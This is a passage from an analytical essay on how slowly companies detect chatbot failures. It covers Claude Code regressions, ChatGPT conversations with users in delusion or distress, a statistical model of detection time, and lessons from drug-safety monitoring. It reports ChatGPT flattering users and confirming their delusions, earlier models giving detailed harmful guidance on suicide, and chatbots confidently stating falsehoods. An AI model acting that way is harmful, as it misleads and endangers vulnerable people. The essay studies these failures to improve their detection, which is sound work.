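Seven months later, the quality of Claude Code declined for different reasons. This time the faults were in the program built around the model and the servers, which were both working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

The first was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model occasionally reasoned so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent so that people could turn it back up, but most didn't change it, and on 7 April the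 company restored the higher default.

The second change contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away, Anthropic shipped a change on 26 March that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn from then on. Claude continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster, which people had reported as a separate problem. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

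On 16 April, alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3%. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

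| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort and lost reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None, in the latest version |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits |

Users who complained about Claude Code on 20 March and 8 April were describing different faults, although both might have written that it had become stupid. Lost reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so two colleagues could use the tool on the same day and disagree about it. Anyone who waited until the second week of April to follow up a March complaint could have found nothing wrong, and then a new fault appeared within days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms differed wildly depending on when people used the program and which features they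 relied on. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, so they should have been well placed to notice its problems, but many of them were using a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning then suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to catch it even when they tried outside versions. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

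Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug that the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many others such a review would catch.

In its account, Anthropic credits the people who used the program's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" with making it possible to identify and fix the problems. An engineer can run a reproducible example, change it and run it again. General complaints also persuaded Anthropic to restore the higher effort setting, which required no debugging.

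This makes the delays hard to divide neatly. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, within days of the first change, but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. It had known about the lower effort setting from the start and had announced it to users inside the program, so much of that change's 34 days went to deciding whether the gain in speed was worth the complaints. The reasoning bug, which lasted 15 days, better indicates how long an unknown fault can survive when a product's users are experts and its developer is already investigating. The length limits lasted only four days, probably because Anthropic was by then testing its prompt line by line.

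After the bugs of 2025, the company promised more sensitive tests and better debugging tools. In 2026 it could immediately rule out its servers as the cause, perhaps because of that work.

### ChatGPT users in delusion or distress, 2025

The first signs of ChatGPT's most serious failure of 2025 came from users who praised it, unlike the unhappy Claude users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI received a rush of emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them better than any human being and was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman asked some of his senior staff to investigate the emails. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this brought the new behaviour to the company's attention.

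So people with the power to act had examples in March, but they did not know how many similar conversations were taking place because nobody was counting. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI had other evidence that month. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more. The researchers published the findings in March. They had the idea of nudging people in very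 long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the suggestion lapsed for months, until reports showed how severely some users had suffered.

A few employees had seen the danger years before. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and some users came to depend on them to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

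Brooks had his three weeks with ChatGPT in May 2025, after the April rollback. By June OpenAI had clearly recognised a pattern. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and afterwards some employees told him about the difficult experiences of relatives and friends. GPT-5, released in August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The same month, after a family sued over their teenage son's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. An October update was meant to help the model recognise distress and calm the conversation down.

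It was only after GPT-5 came out that Heidecke's team estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures therefore cannot show how common the failure was in the spring, when the older model was in use.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases that reporters managed to find, so they don't indicate the total. No single case proves that ChatGPT caused the crisis, because among hundreds of millions of users, some will have a breakdown in any given month whatever the chatbot writes. A transcript in which the chatbot eagerly confirms a delusion is good evidence that it failed the user, but it doesn't show what would have happened to that person otherwise.

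The repair was substantial but incomplete. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, an organisation concerned with children and technology, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with the model it had replaced. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice more specific to the user's symptoms. But it could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, as Brooks's trouble had. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long chats. The MIT researchers also found a large improvement in simulated crises, though the model still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

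OpenAI also introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found the safeguards had not alerted parents.

### Who reads the flagged conversations?

After these events, OpenAI began searching chats for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Software can do the searching, but in serious cases a person still has to read the conversation and decide what to do.

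In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI described how this worked in June 2025, when it handled the account of someone who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police, and the company shut the account down. So at the time of Heidecke's presentation, OpenAI could already find dangerous conversations without a complaint. But the system was designed to catch people who misuse ChatGPT, and a user breaks no rule when the chatbot convinces him that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics.

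Reviewers are also scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. When flagged messages arrive faster than people can read them, each new conversation waits longer for review. A more sensitive detector would flag more messages and make the problem worse, unless the company also hired more reviewers or got better at prioritizing urgent cases.

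*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to show that people also read users' ChatGPT prompts, including sensitive personal ones, to help OpenAI improve its models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. OpenAI probably could not simply move these contractors to safety work, because judging whether a stranger is in danger takes more training than judging whether an answer is good. But their access to conversations suggests that privacy is not the main limit on safety review at OpenAI, though it was part of what limited Anthropic's engineers. Money and priorities seem to be likelier limits.

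Privacy may matter more in future. OpenAI plans to encrypt conversations so that not even the company can read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of vetted reviewers. This would keep strangers from reading people's chats, but it would also leave the detection of slower harms almost entirely to software, since a conversation that encourages a delusion may never contain a threat to anyone's life.

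### The three cases compared

| Failure | First known occurrence | Recognised as a problem | First repair | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Late August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 September | About 10 days |
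| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |
| ChatGPT: delusion and distress | By March 2025 | Between March and June | August | Over 4 months |

Many of the people affected by the Claude faults were programmers who paid for the product and used it daily on work they could check, for example by running the code. Even so, the routing error lasted a month. The affected ChatGPT users were often in no position to object, because the failure was partly that ChatGPT convinced them nothing was wrong. Some of them wrote to OpenAI to praise the product. They also came back every day, for hours at a time, and OpenAI was treating frequent return visits as a sign of success. A company that waits for complaints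 would be slow to notice a failure like this, and might mistake it for success if it judged the product by usage.

But visibility explains only part of the difference. Once Anthropic knew the cause of a fault, it could often undo a setting or a piece of code quickly. OpenAI had no recent version it was willing to restore, so it had to finish a new model. It is also obvious how software should behave once a bug is fixed, but not how much validation a model should give. If we count the March emails as recognition, nearly all of the measurable delay was in repair. Even if we count from June, GPT-5 came out about two months later. More complaints might have led OpenAI to look sooner, but it would still have had to train the new model.

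In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected a larger set of 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and somebody discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours. It was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures of a company's own evaluations. One of her examples closely resembles the Claude cases. In March 2023, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that the model followed instructions differently and had changed its coding style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Bajaj estimates that their forum posts took about a week to bring the change to light.

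These figures don't measure the share of all AI failures that are silent. Bajaj took her incidents from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press, so all of them eventually became public, and most were severe. Including failures that nobody has discovered would raise both the silent share and the median delay. She labelled the incidents herself. A second engineer independently agreed with her on the type of failure for 20 of them, but didn't check whether they were silent. The set also draws on the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999 that few people would call AI. She also treats all five evaluation failures as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

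None of her four real infrastructure failures was silent, and she concludes that ordinary monitoring of error rates is enough to detect such failures promptly. The Claude bugs of 2025 are a clear counterexample. They were infrastructure failures, but they usually made answers slightly worse instead of producing error messages, and Anthropic's performance metrics did not show the decline.

Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a company could have detected with a measurement it had not set up. The three slow cases mostly belong to the second group. Continuous tests on live servers might well have exposed the misrouted requests, and employees would have been more likely to encounter Claude Code's faults if more of them had used the public version. Adler (2025) found in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's safety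 tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent Brooks, but in the spring of 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for people in distress.

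## How do failure rates, reporting rates and background noise set the time to detection?

In August 2025 Anthropic could not at first tell complaints about a real fault in Claude from the complaints that any popular product gets. The model below shows why this happens and how much longer detection takes when fewer people complain. Its round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular company.

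### A simple model of detection time

Suppose that people have N conversations a day with a chatbot and that it fails in a share p of them. The user notices a failure with probability q, and a user who has noticed it reports it with probability r. On average the developer receives L reports of the failure a day, where

L = N × p × q × r

The product q × r is the reporting rate. With 100 million conversations a day and one failure in 10,000, the chatbot fails 10,000 times a day. If 1% of those failures lead to a report, L is 100.

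Some failures, such as the advice to put glue on pizza, are so distinctive that hardly anything else produces the same report. The developer recognises the pattern after a small number of matching reports, k, so the expected wait is k/L days, where L is the average number of these reports per day. If L is 100 and five reports are enough, the expected wait is 72 minutes.

Other failures sound like things users complain about anyway. Suppose b of these ordinary complaints arrive each day. Over T days the developer expects bT of them, but the actual number varies by chance. If people complain independently of one another, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) is the square root of the expected number, √(bT). Meanwhile the failure adds LT reports. The developer can be fairly confident that something is wrong once this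 addition reaches z standard deviations:

LT = z√(bT)

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives the wait:

T = z²b / L²

The table uses z = 3 and 400 ordinary complaints a day.

| Failures reported | Reports a day | Wait for a distinctive failure | Wait for a failure that resembles ordinary complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 72 minutes | 0.36 days (about 9 hours) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 12 hours | 36 days |
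| 0.01% | 1 | 5 days | 3,600 days (almost 10 years) |

A tenfold fall in reporting makes a distinctive failure take ten times as long to detect, but a failure that must be distinguished from ordinary complaints (the last column) takes a hundred times as long. Reports of the failure grow in proportion to time, T, while the chance variation in ordinary complaints grows with √T, so the ratio of the two also grows with √T. With a tenth as many reports, the ratio at any given time is a tenth as large, and reaching the same ratio takes a hundred times as long.

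If anything, the bottom row is too optimistic. In 3,600 days the chatbot would fail 36 million times, and the developer would receive 3,600 complaints about the failure on top of 1.44 million ordinary ones, an increase of 0.25%. A price rise or a wave of new users could easily change the number of ordinary complaints by more than that, so in practice the developer couldn't detect the failure from the number of complaints, however long it waited.

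More detailed reports also shorten the wait, because they reduce b. If users describe a failure so precisely that only four of the 400 ordinary complaints still resemble it, the wait in the middle row falls from 36 days to about nine hours, though the formula is rough when the numbers are this small. This is one reason Anthropic valued specific, reproducible examples. Larger companies also detect failures sooner. A company with a hundredth of the traffic gets a hundredth of both the reports and the ordinary complaints, and waits a hundred times as long.

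### Random sampling

A developer can also read randomly chosen conversations. Neither q nor r matters then, because the developer finds the failure whether or not the user noticed or complained. The chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At one failure in 10,000, a sample of about 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The required sample size is the same whether the chatbot has a million conversations a day or a billion.

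Statisticians also use this calculation in reverse, as the "rule of three". If n random cases contain no failure, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, used the rule to put an upper limit on how many conversations about suicide or self-injury the AI's safeguards could have missed. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the automated checks' results. For a sample of 600, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.5%. That limit is fairly reassuring for a small service, but at 100 million conversations a day it would allow half a million failures.

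Large developers can sample far more conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 700,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about 70 times in the larger sample, enough to estimate its rate. A failure that happens once in a million would have only about an even chance of turning up even once.

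Sampling works only if the reader can recognise a failure. A random sample of 30,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in early August 2025 would have contained about 240 that Anthropic had sent to the wrong servers, but many of the answers might have looked acceptable. Reading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would also take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people use a released model more often, and in more varied ways, than its testers did, so a behaviour too rare to appear in tests can still occur after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers without generating millions of harmless ones. The method steers the model to produce harmful answers more often, then corrects for how much the steering changed the probability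 of each answer. But it gives the probability for a particular input, so somebody still has to guess what users will type and which harm to look for.

### False alarms

People can't read every conversation, so developers use software to pick out the ones worth reading. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. Each day it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 failures, along with about 100,000 conversations in which nothing went wrong, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

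OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system detects. It compares detecting these conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

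False alarms also make rare failures hard to count. Counting every flag in the example as a failure would give a failure rate of 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If an update to the detector made it wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the apparent failure rate would nearly double even though the chatbot had not changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly alter its estimates of how many users show signs of distress.

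Real detectors can do worse than the one in the example. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service and found that it missed about one in nine harmful cases in English. It raised false alarms for bullying, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) and recruiting people to move stolen money. If 1% of messages were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the flags in those three categories would be correct. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct with the same error rates. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because the test included harmless messages that differed from harmful ones by only small edits.

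Some of the misses came from how the service used its scores. For gambling harm, its risk score separated harmful and harmless cases perfectly, yet the action it recommended missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. Lowering a cut-off can easily fix this sort of miss, but in most categories it would also cause more false alarms.

A detector with 8% precision is very good for discovering that a failure exists, though it would be a terrible basis for closing accounts or calling the police. A reviewer who reads 35 random flags has about a 95% chance of finding a real failure. Without the detector, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random conversations from all traffic for the same chance. This only works if someone has built the detector to look for that kind of failure.

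### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, they rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI. The model can therefore be tested on medicine, where the outcomes are now well known.

Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, calculated the chance of detecting a new side effect based on the reporting rate, the number of patients, how common the event is without the drug and how much the drug increases its risk. The chance was generally low. They concluded that when spontaneous reports reveal a new risk, the link between the drug and the event is probably strong.

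A handful of reports can be enough to detect a problem when the event is rare. Begaud et al. (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, used the Poisson distribution to calculate how many reports could occur by coincidence. They considered more than three reports of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin detaches, a strong warning. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* gives the background risk of this reaction as 0.00012%, against 1.1% for pathological gambling. If a million people took a drug and doctors reported one case in ten, coincidence would produce about 1,100 reports of gambling but only 0.12 of the skin reaction, so three reports would be meaningful only for the skin reaction.

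Thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched in November 1957, caused a distinctive birth defect called phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. *The History of Thalidomide* describes how William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered one such baby on 4 May 1961, the first he had seen at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. Two more followed by 8 June. He checked the mothers' notes, found that thalidomide was the only drug they had all received, and on 13 June persuaded the hospital to stop using it.

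Three extra babies with a common birth defect would hardly have stood out to McBride. He put the normal rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5%, or roughly six babies at his hospital in those five weeks, and chance alone would often have raised that number to nine.

The German history fits the model less well, because people noticed the harm long before they could attribute it, and the model has no separate term for attribution. A Munich gynaecologist described a child with phocomelia in 1959 and could find no similar case in the German literature. By the beginning of 1961 doctors knew there was an epidemic but did not know its cause. One parent gave the paediatrician Widukind Lenz a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide. Another doctor found thalidomide in five of 20 case histories, then dismissed the connection because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used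 the drug widely without such births. Lenz made the link in November 1961, four years after the launch, and the drug left the German and British markets that month. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts the number of affected children at over 10,000.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to September 2004, caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are already common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. In one trial it led to 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this rate by more than 80 million users to get a potential 1.3 million extra events. That is probably too high, since the paper's British data show a clear increase only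 after three months of continuous use. But even a tenth of that total, 130,000, would be more than ten times the number of children known to have been harmed by thalidomide.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of detecting the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. In the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports, the link passed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, during or after the drug's withdrawal. In European health records, it had passed a similar threshold in 2000. Hospitals and doctors record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so health records, like random samples of AI conversations, don't depend on someone making a report.

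The four-year difference may overstate the advantage. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and those who didn't, and they note that getting access to the records could have taken up to a year. Their search of the spontaneous reports found no heart attack before late 2003, whereas *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large part of the reports on rofecoxib from 1999 on.

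Other researchers also found the link early in medical records. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use at earlier times. The link was visible within two years of the launch. In *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007), Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues tracked the monthly rate of heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without looking at who had taken the drug. They added up the deviations from the normal level so that a small but lasting excess would accumulate, and set the alarm to go off falsely about once in 50 months. It went off in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, with admissions 9.3% above the expected level.

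An alarm like that would not have identified the cause. A related painkiller, celecoxib, had gone on sale a few months before rofecoxib, and the yearly admission rate had already risen between 1997 and 1998, before either drug was available. The excess disappeared within a month or so of rofecoxib's withdrawal, which is more persuasive evidence, but nobody could have known that in 2000. All these researchers also knew which drug and which harm to examine.

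Even a good comparison can be misread. Patadia and colleagues recount that in June 2000 the US regulator received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of patients on another painkiller, naproxen. At first people attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen on the heart.

### Under-reporting and publicity

Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), covers 37 studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection had not reached the reporting system. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so reporting rates ran from 18% down to 2%. In the model, a failure that resembles ordinary complaints takes 81 times as long to detect at the 2% rate as at the 18% rate.

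Serious drug reactions are not reliably reported at a higher rate than others. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions, but in hospital studies it was 95% for serious reactions too. Canadian doctors reported 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Those roughly 27 reports would still be ample warning if they all concerned one drug.

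Reporting rates can also change suddenly. About 93% of the heart attacks that the WHO database attributes to rofecoxib happened before the drug's withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards. Patadia and colleagues attribute this to publicity, and suggest that doctors may have felt more confident about reporting once the risk was official. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that lawyers' reports grew substantially after a study drew attention to the risk, while doctors' reports stayed constant. Specialists call this stimulated reporting or notoriety bias, as *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains.

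Publicity can produce a surge in reports even when the evidence of harm is much weaker. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted an average of six reports of side effects a month before the press covered the switch, 25.5 a month around the newspaper stories of early 2018, and 79 a month when television covered it later that year. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, while reports of dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7.

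The researchers attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect experience one or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. That is plausible, but if patients normally report fewer than one reaction in ten, a news story could also prompt many of them to report genuine reactions they had kept to themselves. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the counts alone.

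In the model, publicity may raise either L or b. Suppose users report 0.1% of failures and the wait for detection is 36 days. If a news story makes people ten times as likely to report the real failure and has no other effect, the wait drops to about nine hours. If it also multiplies ordinary complaints by ten, the wait is 3.6 days. If it only adds mistaken reports, the wait gets longer.

Many reports about one problem may hide another. Drug-safety analysts often judge whether a reaction is unusually common for one drug by comparing it with reports on all the others. Thousands of reports of heart attacks on a notorious drug can therefore make heart attacks on a new one look unremarkable. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010) investigated this possibility in French data in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*. A company that compares types of complaint in the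 same way could also miss a new problem after a scandal.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats every report as independent and equally informative. Real reports often cluster because one unhappy user writes five times or a fault hits the same people repeatedly, as Claude's routing error did. Clustering makes daily totals vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. If their variance is ten times as large, the wait is ten times as long. Brownstein and colleagues allowed for such variation when they estimated rofecoxib's effect on admissions. But a cluster can speed up recognition if one person sees all of it, as McBride did.

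On social media, who posts a report can matter more than how many people do. One post by a well-known user may reach the developer's chief executive the same day, so a single report is effectively enough (k = 1), while hundreds of messages to a support desk have no effect. Reports also prompt other reports. If each report, including the new ones, prompts half a new report on average, the total doubles. If each prompts more than one, the number keeps growing until people lose interest or run out of examples, and the average daily rate before the first post is a poor predictor of the time to detection.

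A developer also has to watch for many failures at once. With z = 3, chance alone triggers an alarm in about one check in 740, so a developer that checks 1,000 types of complaint every day would get more than one false alarm a day. Raising z to 5 nearly eliminates false alarms but makes each failure take almost three times as long to detect.

Finally, reports speed up detection only if the company takes them seriously. Thalidomide also damaged the nerves of adults who took it for long periods. From April 1959, Grünenthal's representatives were hearing from doctors and pharmacists about symptoms such as abnormally cold hands and feet. When a neurologist wrote to the company that October about three patients with nerve damage, it replied that it had not heard of any such side effects. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases.

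## How many failures pass without a complaint?

Drug-safety researchers can estimate what share of adverse reactions goes unreported. There seems to be no equally direct figure for chatbots, since it would take a full count of both the failures and the complaints about them. Researchers have instead searched large samples of conversations for failures and checked whether the user objected.

### Four failures in five

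The best-known estimate comes from Potts and Sudhof, who used WildChat, a public collection of just over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously. Potts and Sudhof had AI models label 100,000 of these conversations and found a failure in 62,557. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign of noticing. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or complaining. The remaining 9% were mixed, as when a user corrects a wrong fact but doesn't notice that the chatbot also ignored one of their requirements.

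A model first tagged each conversation with signals from a list of about 60. Some signals describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as a factual error or an unstated assumption, and others describe the user's, such as repeating a request or expressing frustration. A model then decided whether the conversation had failed, whether the user had reacted, and which of eight patterns the failure fitted.

The most common pattern is the walkaway, in which the user simply leaves. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and in a "drift", it moves away from the user's original goal. A "mystery failure" is a conversation that went wrong without fitting any of the scheme's other patterns.

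An earlier version of the paper used a larger sample and a stricter definition of failure, which required the chatbot to miss the user's goal. It found failures in 18% of conversations, compared with 63% in the current version, so the number of failures depends heavily on the definition. Drift was then the most common pattern, and walkaways made up only 5.9% of failures. But the share of failures that were invisible, meaning users passed over them in silence, was 78%, almost exactly the same as now.

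That share also varies by subject. Failures are unusually visible in software development because programmers can test what they get, whereas someone who receives a mediocre short story may never decide that anything failed. In the earlier version, creative writing and interface design had unusually high rates of drift, and mystery failures were concentrated in creative writing, content production and lifestyle questions. Potts and Sudhof caution that the statistic they used for these comparisons can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts are weaker in the plain percentages.

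### How much of the silence comes from short conversations?

In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. These conversations end with the chatbot's answer, so they can't contain an objection to it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

This could account for the whole difference. Suppose every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, along with half of the failures in longer ones. The overall invisible share would then be 79% if one-message conversations supplied 58% of all failures, and they make up 63% of all conversations. This would also explain why the invisible share stayed the same when the definition of failure changed so much.

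If someone asks one question, gets a wrong answer and leaves, a developer searching its chats for complaints will find nothing. But we can't tell from a one-message conversation whether the user believed the answer. They may have seen the mistake and looked the answer up elsewhere, or tried again in a new chat, which would count as a separate conversation. The better estimate comes from users who kept talking and so had a chance to object. About half of the failures in their conversations drew no reaction.

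None of these percentages measures how often users report failures. A user who writes "no, that's wrong" makes the failure visible in the transcript, but the developer learns of it only if a person or a program reads the transcript. A user who says nothing in the chat could still press the thumbs-down button or complain on social media. I would guess that far fewer than one failure in five leads to a report, but this study can't show that.

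The walkaway label is less reliable than the others. Potts and Sudhof say it is the hardest pattern to identify, because the only evidence is that the user stopped writing. Satisfied users also leave without a word, so the label depends on a model rating the last answer as inadequate. Labellers who saw only the transcript agreed 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway, with a kappa of 0.16 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When they also had the signals from the first stage, agreement rose to 79% and kappa to 0.59, but labellers who start from the same signals will share any mistakes in them. They agreed more on the basic question of whether a conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted, with a kappa of 0.62 from transcripts alone and 0.77 with the signals.

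The researchers also have a commercial interest in the answer. Both work at Bigspin AI. In *llms.txt* (2026), a file describing the company to AI systems, Bigspin AI advertises that it detects conversation failures that standard monitoring misses. The researchers have published their code and data, so anyone can check the labels.

### Do newer models fail as quietly?

The models that gave the WildChat answers in 2023 and 2024 are now very old. In the earlier version of the paper, Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, to review about 1,000 of the failures. It classified 94% as involving problems likely to persist in a more capable model, because they came from the chatbot's behavior rather than the limits of its ability. In 79% of the failures, for instance, the chatbot had answered when it should have asked what the user meant.

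In a more direct test, newer models answered 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The reviewing model had judged whether the same problems would persist, not how often, but its forecast is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than three quarters.

Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is weak evidence about users because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers. The earlier review gives a better reason to expect invisible failures from newer models. It attributed 20% of visible failures mainly to a lack of ability, compared with 1% to 5% for most kinds of invisible failure. If that is right, visible failures would fall faster than invisible ones as models became more capable, and a larger share of the remaining failures would be invisible.

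### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

A conversation can count as a failure in WildChat because the chatbot missed a detail of the request. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something much more serious. The team, which includes two Anthropic employees, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

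Language models rated each conversation and then summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

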